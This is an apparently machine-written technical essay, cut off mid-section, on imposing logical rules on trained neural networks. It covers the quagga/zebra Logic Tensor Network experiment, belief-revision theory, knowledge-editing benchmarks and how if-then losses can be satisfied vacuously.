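# Testing whether a rule imposed on a trained model changes its behaviour coherently and beyond the rule itself

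## How a user's rule is put into a trained network

Rule-based correction changes the behaviour of a neural network that has already been trained. A user notices that the network gets some kind of case wrong, writes down a rule it should follow, and retrains or edits the network until its outputs fit the rule. The rule has an "if" part, called the condition, which describes the inputs it covers, and a "then" part, called the consequence, which states what the output must be. It is written in a notation exact enough for a computer to check. Much of the work on rule-based correction comes from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, count a method as neurosymbolic only if symbols with a well-defined meaning are directly involved in the network's learning or use.

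Many tools can explain why a network gave some output, but they do no more than explain. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, complained that a user who finds a fault this way can only collect more data and retrain, which steers the result indirectly. A rule lets the user steer it more directly. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2024) presents the method as a way of bringing AI systems into line with human intentions. It illustrates the method with an example small enough to follow number by number, about the quagga, an extinct animal of the horse family with a brown striped coat.

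### The classifier and its concept probes

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class in its training data. It computes these scores through layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights. The numbers a layer produces for a given picture are its activations. The classifier in the quagga experiment is GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and one of its classes is "zebra".

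A rule about stripes needs a score for "striped", but the authors had only a zebra output. They therefore use a concept probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations to tell whether a concept is present. *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?* (2025) uses the same example, in which a designer tests whether a network picks up on stripes by training a linear classifier on one layer's activations to respond when stripes appear. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, so any information it finds must already be fairly explicit in the layer.

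Wagner and d'Avila Garcez trained four such probes, for stripes, dots, zigzags and equids (the horse family, including zebras). They trained each probe on 150 pictures that show its concept and 150 that do not. Such probes read the network's activations without changing the network.

In the fullest account of the experiment, Wagner's doctoral thesis *Reasoning About What Has Been Learned* (2022), a probe enters the logic only if it reaches an accuracy of 0.85. That threshold is reasonable for one concept, but rules combine several. If three probes were each right 85% of the time and their mistakes were independent, all three would be right together on only about 61% of pictures. The probes in the experiment may have been much more accurate than the threshold requires, but their individual accuracies are not reported.

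### Degrees of truth

Training proceeds by small steps. For each weight, the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, and shifts the weight accordingly. Classical logic gives such a procedure nothing to work with, since a statement is either true or false and has no slope in between. Logic Tensor Networks, the framework behind the quagga experiment, replace true and false with degrees of truth from 0 to 1. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, recommend these formulas, where a and b stand for the truth of two statements about one input:

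- not a: 1 − a
- a and b: a × b
- if a then b: 1 − a + a × b

When a and b are exactly 0 or 1, the formulas give the same answers as classical logic. For values in between, they give degrees of truth. If a picture scores 0.9 for the condition and 0.2 for the consequence, "if a then b" has the value 1 − 0.9 + 0.18, or 0.28. Other formulas also match classical logic at 0 and 1, but Badreddine and colleagues prefer this set because many alternatives produce training signals that vanish or become extremely large. The preferred formulas still need small adjustments near 0 and 1 to avoid the same problems.

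A rule is about all inputs, so the separate truth values still have to become one number. For "all", the framework takes each input's shortfall from full truth and averages the shortfalls in a way that a setting called p controls:

1 − [((1 − a₁)^p + … + (1 − aₙ)^p) / n]^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. A larger p gives more weight to the worst cases, and as p grows the result approaches the truth value of the single worst input. The result is the rule's satisfaction, a score from 0 to 1 for how far the model's outputs make the rule true over a set of inputs.

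Retraining then means changing the weights to increase satisfaction. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which applies this method to business processes such as loan approvals, uses the simplest form of the objective, a loss of 1 minus the satisfaction of all the rules together. According to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), this kind of training also penalises the part of the network that extracts the concepts whenever that part's output breaks a rule.

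When a rule's condition is false (a = 0), the "if-then" formula gives 1 whatever the consequence, so a picture of a teapot satisfies every rule about zebras. The inputs for which the condition is true form the rule's coverage, and inputs outside it raise a satisfaction score averaged over all inputs. Badreddine and colleagues work through a case with three inputs, where the condition is false for the first and true for the other two, and the consequence has truth 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. With the ordinary mean, the rule scores (1 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 3, about 0.833, over all three inputs and 0.75 over the two covered ones. The first input raises the score even though its consequence has the lowest truth, because the rule does not apply to it. Their framework lets a user restrict the average to inputs that meet a condition. The restricted and unrestricted versions of a rule are equivalent in classical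 logic, but here they give different scores.

### Querying, adding a rule and retraining

Earlier users of Logic Tensor Networks mostly trained on data and rules together from the start. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez take a network that has already learned its task and put it through a cycle, which Wagner also writes out as an algorithm. The user phrases a question about the network as a formula, and the computer works out how true it is. If the truth value falls below a threshold that the user has chosen, the formula joins the list of rules. Training resumes from the saved weights, with satisfaction of the enlarged list as its goal. Then the user asks again, and stops when the answers are acceptable. (The same authors had earlier used rules in this way to even out a model's treatment of men and women.)

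With GoogLeNet they began by asking whether every striped equid is a zebra, or in their notation

∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) → zebra(x)

where "equid" and "stripe" are probe scores and "zebra" is the network's own output. Over 3,000 ImageNet pictures the formula scored 0.98. The authors conclude that the network assigns any horse-like object with stripes to the zebra class. That may well be right, but they do not report how many of the 3,000 pictures showed a striped equid. On an ordinary mean, a set with 60 of them would score 0.98 even if the network called none of the 60 a zebra.

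They then showed the network a picture of a quagga. The probes registered an equid and stripes, and the network classed the picture as a zebra. Whether that is a mistake is for the user to decide, and the authors suppose a user who wants quaggas kept apart. They added two more probes, for "black and white" and "colourful", and tied them together so that the two scores exclude each other. The new rule was that striped equids which are not black and white are not zebras:

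∀x: equid(x) ∧ stripe(x) ∧ ¬bw(x) → ¬zebra(x)

The rule's satisfaction rose from 0.09 before retraining to 0.94 after five training iterations. By then, the network scored the quagga 0.08 as a zebra and 0.97 as a "striped equid".

The formulas above show what these figures establish. Working the rule through them, a picture's shortfall from full truth comes to a plain product:

equid × stripe × (1 − bw) × zebra

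For the quagga after retraining, the first two factors multiply to 0.97 and the last is 0.08. The shortfall is therefore at most 0.08, and the rule is at least 0.92 true of that picture, whatever the colour probe gives. On this one picture, retraining did what the user asked, and the zebra score fell while the probes still detected a striped equid.

### What a satisfaction of 0.94 leaves open

With an ordinary mean, a score of 0.94 can arise when every picture obeys the rule to degree 0.94, or when 94% of pictures obey it perfectly and 6% break it outright. In a set of 3,000 pictures, that 6% would be 180 complete failures. The two networks would behave very differently but get the same score.

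The experiment was probably stricter than that. Wagner's thesis gives p = 2 as the setting for these tests, and the squaring makes wholly wrong pictures lower the score sharply. With a score of 0.94, at most about 0.4% of pictures can be wholly wrong, or 11 in 3,000. In a set of fewer than 278 pictures, none can be. This counts in the 2024 paper's favour, although the paper leaves out the value of p and mentions only a "generalised mean".

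A larger gap is that the paper does not report which pictures were used to score the new rule. Because the shortfall is a product, a picture breaks the rule badly only if it scores high as an equid, as striped and as a zebra, and low as black and white. For the set to start at 0.09, more than three quarters of its pictures must have had a shortfall above one half, under either kind of mean. A general sample of ImageNet could not give that figure, since most of its photographs show no equid and so satisfy the rule automatically.

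So the set was presumably special. It may have held pictures much like the quagga, in which case 0.94 is a result about quagga-like pictures. It may also have held ordinary zebra photographs that the colour probe scored low for black-and-white because of the grass and sky. In that case, five iterations of retraining could have made the network stop classifying real zebras as zebras while the score rose. This second possibility is speculative, but the reported figures do not exclude it, and a single check on ordinary zebras could have ruled it out.

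That check is missing, along with several others. Neither the published text of *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* nor Wagner's thesis reports, for the network after retraining:

- the zebra score of any quagga picture other than the one in the example
- results for other equids, such as horses, donkeys, or a zebra under warm evening light
- whether the network still classes ordinary zebras as zebras
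- accuracy on the remaining ImageNet classes, or which class the quagga moved to when it left "zebra"
- the colour probe's scores, on the quagga or on anything else

The colour probe matters because the rule's satisfaction is calculated from a product of scores. Satisfaction rises if the zebra score falls, which is what the user wanted, but it rises equally if the network starts to count brown animals as black and white. For the quagga, the paper reports the equid, stripe and zebra scores but not the colour score.

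In 2021 Wagner and d'Avila Garcez drew a stronger conclusion from the same number, writing that the rise to 0.94 indicates that among striped equids "only black and white objects" now count as zebras. The thesis repeats the sentence, and the 2024 paper drops it. The 2024 wording is safer, because the earlier claim covers every striped equid and the evidence covers only an undescribed set and one named picture. But Wagner and d'Avila Garcez never offered the quagga as a test. One of the journal's reviewers called the manuscript a position paper, in a comment that Wagner quotes in *NAI Review Revision* (2024), and the experiment is meant to show that the method can be carried out, which it does.

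### Other ways to impose a rule

Instead of retraining a network on a formula, a user can leave its weights unchanged and override its outputs. Wagner describes systems in which an added component adjusts the network's predictions to fit the rules, and Mättas and colleagues mention shields, which are filters that block disallowed actions while a system runs. The network itself still has the fault, so the correction lasts only as long as the added component or shield stays in place.

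A user can also edit the training data, for instance by adding quagga photographs with a separate label, and train the network again. The network then gets the rule only through examples, and the edit changes the mix of examples.

In another family of methods, the user specifies what the outputs must be for chosen inputs, and an algorithm calculates a small change to the weights that meets those requirements. These methods guarantee nothing about other inputs unless the user adds requirements for them.

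Rules are usually put into language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training steers the language model towards answers that the second model rates highly. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez call this method "unethical and ineffective", partly because it harms workers who must label disturbing material. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) still argues for sharing symbolic knowledge with models instead.

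### From a higher score to a corrected model

Whichever route the user takes, the evidence at the end tends to look alike: the rule held to a low degree before and holds to a high degree now. Getting from there to "the network is corrected" takes an inference, and most of its premises concern things that a satisfaction score does not measure. Written out for a rule whose satisfaction has risen on some set of inputs, the argument runs:

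1. The change is coherent. What follows from the rule now holds too, and outputs on which the rule has no bearing stayed as they were.
2. The rule became true through its consequence, and not because its condition became false. For the one quagga picture the reported scores support this. For the rest of the set there are no scores to go by.
3. The concepts in the rule kept their meaning, so that a high "striped" score still goes with stripes.
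4. The change reaches inputs that played no part in the retraining.
5. The rule as written requires what the user wanted. Rules that compare two groups make this hard to judge, since a network can treat both alike by treating both badly.
6. Groups that the rule does not name, but that resemble or overlap with those it does, are no worse off.
7. Adding the rule did not distort the mix of inputs and labels from which the network learns.
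8. Therefore the network now behaves as the user intended.

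## What counts as a coherent change

The first premise of that argument is that the change was coherent. For a rule imposed on a trained network, a change is coherent if it meets three requirements:

1. The rule holds. Wherever its condition is true, the output is what the consequence states.
2. What follows from the rule holds too, including what follows from it together with other things that the user takes as settled.
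3. Outputs on which neither the rule nor its consequences have any bearing stay as they were.

A network can meet some of these and fail the rest. Suppose retraining had made the quagga network give every picture a zebra score of 0. The network would satisfy the rule that striped equids which are not black and white are not zebras, along with everything that follows from the rule alone, but it could no longer identify any zebras. Or suppose a programmer stores the one quagga picture and makes the network return "not a zebra" whenever it receives that exact file. All other outputs stay the same, so the network still classifies a second photograph of the same quagga as a zebra.

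### The theory behind the requirements

The requirements come from belief revision, the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new. The standard theory, from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, is called AGM after their initials. Two of them had previously worked on changes in legal codes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), so the theory has been connected with rules from the start.

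AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that already contains everything that follows from it. Nobody has beliefs like that. The philosopher Isaac Levi therefore read the set as what an agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has worked it out. When a new sentence arrives, the revised set must satisfy several postulates, which in plain words are:

- Success: the new sentence is in the revised set.
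- Closure: so is everything that follows from the revised set.
- Consistency: the revised set contains no contradiction, unless the new sentence contradicts itself.
- Inclusion and vacuity: if the new sentence is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent adds it and whatever the combination implies, adds nothing else, and gives up nothing.
- Extensionality: two wordings of the same statement lead to the same revision.

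The requirement that the rule holds comes from success, and the requirement about its consequences comes from closure and consistency. Extensionality means that rewording the rule should make no difference. The requirement that everything else stays the same comes from the principle of minimal change, which underlies the whole list. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) applies this framework to machine learning and states the principle as modifying the belief set as little as possible in response to new input.

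### Minimal change needs a ranking

The postulates protect old beliefs only when the new sentence is compatible with them. When a user corrects a network, the new sentence usually contradicts them. An agent that responds to any contradiction by forgetting all its old beliefs, keeping only the new sentence and what follows from it, still satisfies every postulate above. This agent is a limiting case of the AGM construction, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the way it gives up beliefs as highly unrealistic.

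To do better, the agent needs a ranking of its old beliefs to choose which ones to keep. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, so an agent forced to choose would usually give up a single factual statement rather than a law of nature.

The quagga case shows how much depends on the ranking. These three statements cannot all be true:

- Every striped equid is a zebra. (The network's outputs fitted this before the correction.)
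- Striped equids that are not black and white are not zebras. (This is the new rule.)
- This picture shows a striped equid that is not black and white.

The Success postulate requires keeping the new rule, so at least one of the other two statements must be given up, and the postulates do not settle which. The user wanted the network to drop the old generalisation, but it could equally keep the generalisation and start counting the quagga as black and white, which makes the rule's condition false. Gärdenfors's advice, applied mechanically, even favours this second outcome, because the statement about all striped equids looks like a law and the statement about one picture looks like a single fact. Without the quagga picture there would be no conflict, and the agent would keep the old generalisation, add the rule, and conclude that every striped equid is black and white.

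A user also cannot infer the ranking from the network's outputs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support it and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. On these two matters they believe the same things. Then both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her to vote against it, and neither has made a mistake. Two networks with identical outputs before a correction could likewise both change coherently and end up with different outputs.

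So the user has to supply the ranking, at least in part. A simple way to do this is Makinson's "screened revision", in which the agent has a core of beliefs that no revision may change and accepts new information only if it is consistent with that core. For an image classifier, the core could be a set of labelled pictures, including ordinary zebras, whose classes must not change. If no retrained network can satisfy the rule without changing at least one of those classes, the rule is probably at fault. Screened revision also addresses a common objection to the success postulate, that a rational agent should sometimes reject new information.

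### Whether a network has beliefs at all

AGM assumes an agent with beliefs, and a neural network may not have any. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems with treating the editing of language models as belief revision, and four of them concern this assumption. A language model learns from text by many authors, so it may imitate different people in different contexts, and then it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. It may be more like a database, in which case the people who built it are responsible for any contradictions. Ordinary training also doesn't teach a model how to revise its beliefs. An edit typically consists of a few training steps that make one output more likely, and there is no obvious reason to expect this to produce rational updating. Finally, a model can express uncertainty either in its wording or in the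 probabilities it gives to words, and an edit may change the wrong one.

Training on human feedback does push models towards truthful, consistent answers, and some philosophers regard that as enough for having beliefs. But Hase and colleagues point out that when an edit to a model fails to carry over to related answers, it is hard to tell whether the editing method was bad, the model could not keep its beliefs consistent, or the model was only imitating inconsistent text.

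This objection is a good reason to be cautious about blaming the method. It matters less for the definition, because a user can check all three requirements on the model's outputs. GoogLeNet presumably has no beliefs about quaggas, but a user can still check whether it classifies horses as it did before. The objection does show the need for a baseline, because if a model never connected two facts, its failure to connect them after an edit is little evidence about the edit.

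A harder problem is that people often cannot say what follows from a new statement. Hase and colleagues show that a new fact may be compatible with several possible worlds, none of them clearly closest to the actual one. In their example, if Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both could be American or both could be Canadian. Such edits have no list of correct consequences to test against. If-then rules are somewhat easier to test, since at least their direct consequences are clear.

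### Hard cases for the zebra rule

The zebra rule has a clear logical form, but some ordinary pictures are difficult cases for it. The third column of the table gives the zebra score that a coherent change would produce.

| Picture | Does the rule apply? | Zebra score after a coherent change | What the user presumably wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra caked in brown mud, stripes visible | Yes | Low | High |
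| Zebra in a sepia photograph | Yes, if "black and white" describes the picture; no, if it describes the animal | Low, or unchanged | High |
| Zebra foal with brown stripes | Yes | Low | High |
| Plain brown horse | No, since it has no stripes | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Quagga in a black-and-white photograph | No, if "black and white" describes the picture | Unchanged, so probably high | Low |

If the muddy zebra scores 0.9 as an equid, 0.8 as striped, 0.3 as black and white and 0.9 as a zebra, the rule falls short of full truth by 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) × 0.9, or about 0.45. Retraining will therefore lower the zebra score, even though the network identified the animal correctly. If the mud also hides the stripes, the rule no longer applies and the score should not change.

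Which change counts as coherent for the sepia photograph depends on what the concept probe learned. A probe trained on pictures labelled "black and white" might respond to the colours of the whole image or to the animal's coat, and the formula is the same in both cases.

The horse example tests whether the network's behaviour outside the rule stayed the same. A horse satisfies the rule automatically, so a satisfaction score cannot detect any drift in how the network classifies horses. The network could plausibly drift here because a brown horse resembles a quagga in most respects other than stripes.

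The mistake with the foal comes from the rule, not the network. Zebra foals often have brown stripes, which a user thinking only of quaggas could easily forget. Applying a rule coherently means following all its consequences, including those of any mistake in the rule. Suppose the corrected network then counts zebras in photographs from a nature reserve. It follows the rule, draws the right consequences and classifies horses as before, but its counts leave out many of the young. A less coherent network, which had learned to reject the quagga but still accepted foals, would count more accurately.

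The argument therefore requires both that the change is coherent and that the rule matches what the user wanted. A rule about where the stripes stop might have worked better here, since quaggas had few or no stripes on their hindquarters. Hase and colleagues describe a related problem with edited facts, where the model receives only an input and an output, with no source or surrounding conversation to help interpret them. The network likewise receives the zebra rule without the user's reason for it, that quaggas are a different kind of animal.

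Translating constraints into formal notation can introduce errors. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested how well language models write constraints in several notations. With the same style of prompt, Gemma 4 31B had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.991 in CPMpy and 0.715 in DIMACS.

### Ripple effects of edited facts

Most of the evidence on whether consequences follow from a change comes from language models, because a user can ask them questions. Researchers first changed single facts in a model's weights, such as the team a footballer plays for. They checked that the model gave the new answer, even when the question was reworded, and that its answers about unrelated subjects stayed the same. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) argued that these checks miss most of what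 should change. If Lionel Messi moves to a new team, the league he plays in and the country he lives in may change too.

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark of edits to facts from Wikidata, a public database, with roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit, and used it to test three editing methods. ROME calculates a small change to the weights in one layer that makes the model give the new answer. MEMIT extends this to many facts at once. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary training step into a more precise edit. To keep the comparison fair, they counted only edits that had succeeded, and only test questions for which the model had given the relevant facts correctly before the edit.

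The table gives the results for GPT-2, averaged over three groups of edits, with the range across the three methods. In the examples, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

| What the test checks | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is the new sibling's sibling | 26.5–39.1% |
| Combining the edit with facts about the new person | The profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0–37.9% |
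| Reaching the edit through another subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6–39.1% |
| Other facts about Prince that should not change | Prince's mother | 34.4–39.1% |

Only questions that used another name for the same person were easy, with accuracy of at least 86.8% in every setting. Averaged over all six kinds of test, the weight-editing methods scored between 38 and 66% across models with up to 20 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

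The last row of the table, perhaps the worst, covers facts the model knew before the edit and had no reason to change. It got more than 60% of them wrong afterwards. In an analysis of 200 failures in each of several settings, the model gave a new wrong answer or said the answer was unknown at least 68% of the time, rather than repeating its old answer. So edits often damaged nearby knowledge as well as failing to spread.

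Cohen and colleagues also left the weights unchanged and put the new fact into the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that". This scored 29 points higher than ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and more than 10 points higher on GPT-NeoX. Those models could evidently infer many of the consequences when the fact was in the prompt, but changing the weights did not make use of that ability. ROME also worked better in larger models. The benchmark did not check distant facts, for instance whether changing the capital of France alters the model's answer about the population of Poland.

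Many consequences are only probable. For example, someone who studied architecture is likely to be an architect. To test these, Hase and colleagues trained a small language model (83 million parameters) from scratch on sentences about an invented world. They had set how likely one fact made another in that world, so they could calculate exactly what an ideal reasoner would conclude after each of 5,000 edits. The model learned every edited fact. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, such as a person's occupation after a change of university, the model was right 1% of the time, down from 97% before the edits. Its answers about other people hardly changed.

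The model also failed on consequences that were certain. After one edit, it correctly completed the sentence about where a woman had studied, yet did not accept the same sentence followed by "is true". Showing how much of this incoherence comes from editing requires a baseline. The model's errors on this kind of test averaged 0.40 before any edit and 0.52 after, so most of the incoherence predated the edits. Hase and colleagues note that a larger model, with better logical abilities, might do better.

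### Editing whole rules

More recent work edits rules directly, which is closer to what the zebra user does. Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *RuleEdit*, collected legal, medical and historical rules together with individual cases. One rule sets the penalty for driving with a breath alcohol concentration between 0.20% and 0.80%, and a case derived from it asks about a driver at 0.56%. They edited rules into LLaMA-2-7B one after another and scored the overlap between the model's words and the right answer from 0 to 100. These are the results on a mixed set after all the edits:

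| Method | The rule as edited | The rule reworded | Cases derived from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| MEND | 10.1 | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| GRACE | 85.8 | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| RTE, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose | 38.8 | 38.0 | 39.3 |

GRACE stores each edit separately and swaps in a stored value when an input is close enough to an edited one. Its scores are what we would expect from a lookup table. A user who tested only the rule as written would conclude that the correction had worked, even though it fails in nearly every case the rule covers.

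ROME failed for a different reason. On the same mixed set, it scored 95.3 on derived cases after three edits and 5.8 after a hundred. Three edits is a tiny sample, and on legal rules alone the score was already down to 5.9 after three. Still, scores on the rules themselves also collapsed, which suggests that repeated edits ruined the model and changed its behaviour beyond the edits. Zhou and colleagues saw the same when they used ROME to edit individual cases one by one, and performance on arithmetic word problems eventually fell to zero. RTE avoids this by freezing the weights and adding learned signals to each question. It applies a rule to its cases about as well as it states the rule, but does neither very well.

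*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 rules of mathematics and physics, each in three forms: a formula, a description in words and a worked numerical instance. It changes every rule into a false one. For example, the geometric mean of a and b becomes √(a + b), so the edited model should say that the geometric mean of 16 and 9 is 5, when it is really 12. A model with a perfect score on this benchmark would apply the false rules consistently across all three forms.

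On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, MEMIT scored 88.88% on the edited statements themselves but 11.25% on a measure of whether the model had the rule right across all three forms (formulas, descriptions and worked instances). To find out why, Wang and colleagues blurred the words that name the rule, restored the original activations one layer at a time, and measured how far the right answer recovered. Restoring early layers (2 to 4 in GPT-J) helped most for formulas and descriptions, while restoring middle layers (13 to 15) helped most for worked instances. An edit to only one of these groups of layers could therefore easily miss some of the forms.

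The paper's own method edits both regions and raised the score across the three forms from 11.25% to 84.92%. This may overstate the gain in coherence, because the method writes all three forms into the model, whereas the older methods edited each form separately. On another model, Qwen2-7B, MEMIT scored 19.63%, a version that edited all three forms but ignored the finding about layers scored 82.50%, and the full method scored 87.63%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from supplying the consequences directly. The choice of layers mattered more for applying the rule to numbers, where it raised the score from about 51% to 65%.

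This suggests that users could benefit from writing out the consequences they care about and training on those too, but it is weaker evidence that a model works out consequences from a rule. Unrelated outputs also changed. On the standard test of whether they are preserved, the new method scored between 34 and 52% across four models. All the models in these rule-editing experiments had at most 8 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over.

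### Which consequences to test

A test of consequences depends on listing the right ones. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, generated the list automatically by searching a database for patterns and turning them into rules. They report a gap of up to 24% between questions about an edited fact and questions about what it entails. But one of their examples changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian and requires the model to change her husband's nationality too, because spouses typically share one. Many couples have different nationalities, so a model that left the husband's unchanged would lose marks even though its change would be more coherent by the definition above. The absolute scores were also low. With ROME on one version of GPT-2, answers scored 16.36 out of 100 for the edited facts and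 8.67 for the entailed ones, so there was little successful editing to carry over.

*ChainEdit* (2025) uses patterns of this kind to make edits as well as to test them. It searches Wikidata for relations that often have an inverse, and for chains of relations that often link the same two things as a single relation. Keeping the patterns that occur frequently enough gave 3,120 candidate rules, so the user doesn't have to write out each consequence by hand. But a frequent pattern can have exceptions, and if the method treats the pattern as strict, the changes it makes for coherence will include unwanted side effects.

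### Training a model to be consistent

The methods described so far start from one edit and try to spread its effects. Other work tries to make the model's answers consistent in general, in the hope that a later correction would also change the answers that follow from it. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites an experiment in which LLaMA-2 70B contradicted itself, answering "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not.

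The survey describes one remedy that leaves the network unchanged. A system called BeliefBank records the model's answers, each with a weight, and a program called a solver flips those that clash with the others. The solver looks for the set of answers that lowers the total weight least, so the ranking that AGM requires exists here as actual numbers. BeliefBank also feeds relevant answers back to the model as context for further questions.

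The alternative is to train consistency into the weights. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), by Diego Calanzone, Stefano Teso and Antonio Vergari, does this and builds on a penalty called semantic loss. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the answers satisfy a constraint if each is drawn independently with the probability the model gives it. For a single "if-then" rule, the probability of satisfying the constraint equals the rule's degree of truth in Logic Tensor Networks.

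Lowering this penalty makes a model's answers more consistent, but not necessarily correct. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to both "an albatross is an organism" and "an albatross is not an organism". Exactly one should be true, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18, which gives a penalty of about 1.7. Training can lower the penalty equally well by reducing either probability, so a model that gave the first statement a probability near 0 and the second a probability near 1 would have almost no penalty. Training therefore has to include facts as well as constraints. The test also has to include constraints that were left out of training, because a model can satisfy the ones it was trained on by memorising the answers.

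## Satisfying a rule by making its condition false

Retraining can make an if-then rule true by making its condition false instead of changing the consequence, which is called vacuous satisfaction. For example, the network can satisfy the zebra rule without lowering the quagga's zebra score if it stops detecting stripes or a horse-like animal, or starts scoring the brown coat as black and white.

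### The slopes of the if-then formula

The if-then formula in Logic Tensor Networks, known as the Reichenbach implication, is as follows, with a for the condition and c for the consequence:

truth = 1 − a + ac

Training moves each score according to its slope, which is how fast the truth value changes as that score increases. The slope is c − 1 for the condition and a for the consequence. Since c − 1 is never positive, the rule can lower the condition's score but never raise it.

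Suppose a network is confident that the condition holds (a = 0.97) but gets the output wrong (c = 0.05). The rule's truth is about 0.08, and its slopes are −0.95 with respect to a and 0.97 with respect to c, so training pushes a down about as hard as it pushes c up. If the network is instead unsure about the condition (a = 0.5) and c is unchanged, the slopes are −0.95 and 0.5, so training pushes almost twice as hard on the condition as on the consequence.

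The score that is pushed harder at first also gains a growing advantage, because lowering the condition weakens the push on the consequence, and raising the consequence weakens the push on the condition. If the two scores could move independently in very small steps, a² − (1 − c)² would stay constant, which determines where each case ends. The confident network would end with the consequence fully true and the condition at about 0.20. The unsure one would end with the condition at 0 and the consequence at only 0.19. Satisfaction would be 1 in both cases. Scores in a real network depend on shared weights, so they won't follow these paths exactly, but the formula alone does not favour the correction the user had in mind.

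### The raven paradox in training

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, connect this problem to a puzzle about evidence that the philosopher Carl Hempel published in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", and a green apple is an example of the second statement. If examples of a statement support both it and any equivalent statement, then a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black.

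Satisfaction scores have the same oddity. One network might identify a thousand black ravens and one white raven, while another identifies a thousand objects that are neither black nor ravens, plus one white raven. The rule "All ravens are black" gets the same score for both, although the second network has never found a black raven.

The many irrelevant objects also affect training. For an object that scores 0 as a raven and 0 as black, the slopes are −1 for the condition and 0 for the consequence. That object's raven score cannot fall any lower, but the weights that produce it also produce the scores of real ravens. In a collection with few ravens, most of the push may therefore be towards detecting ravens less.

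The zebra rule is less exposed to this problem because its consequence is "not a zebra". That is already true of a teapot, so a teapot exerts almost no push. It is false of ordinary zebras, so they do exert a push, and raising their black-and-white score would make the rule truer. This is harmless for zebras, but the change could carry over to quaggas. Averaging with p = 2 should help. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken et al., 2020) shows that this kind of average scales each input's push by how far the input falls short of satisfying the rule, so a zebra that already scores as black and white exerts little push.

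### When the condition should change

Switching off the push on the condition does not work. Van Krieken and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with labels for only 1% of the pictures. They added rules such as "if x is a zero and y is a zero, then x and y are the same digit". Adding the rules with the Reichenbach formula raised the classifier's accuracy from 95.0% to 96.9%, even though only 8% of the total push went to consequences.

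They also tried the Gödel implication, whose slope for the condition is always 0. Accuracy fell to 90.6%, and only 7% of the push on consequences went in the right direction. The Łukasiewicz implication pushes on consequences in the same way but also pushes equally hard on conditions, and its accuracy was 97.0%.

Van Krieken and colleagues argue that changing the condition is often the best correction. If a network reports a white raven, it may have the colour wrong, or the species, or both, or it may have found a real exception. Most objects are neither black nor ravens, so the likeliest mistake is the species. In their experiment, 99% of the Reichenbach formula's push on conditions was in the right direction. This is less impressive than it sounds, because their longer paper puts the threshold for beating random guessing at 99%. (Two digits picked at random are both zeros only about once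 in a hundred.)

A user who corrects a trained network, by contrast, has usually looked at the picture that prompted the rule. For the quagga, the user knows that the animal is striped, horse-like and brown, so the rule's condition is true and only the zebra score should fall. For a zebra photographed at sunset, which the colour probe may wrongly score as not black and white, the colour score should rise and the zebra score should stay the same. For a sofa with a brown zebra print that scores 0.6 as an equid, the equid score should fall. The formula is the same in all three cases, so the information about which score is wrong has to come from elsewhere, such as concept labels.

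### A true rule that damaged a working model

He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, show what can happen without such labels. They built a dataset of coloured shapes in which every blue shape was a circle and every circle was blue, with similar pairings for three other colours. Their model initially predicted the colours correctly. They then trained it using only shape labels and the single rule "if blue, then circle".

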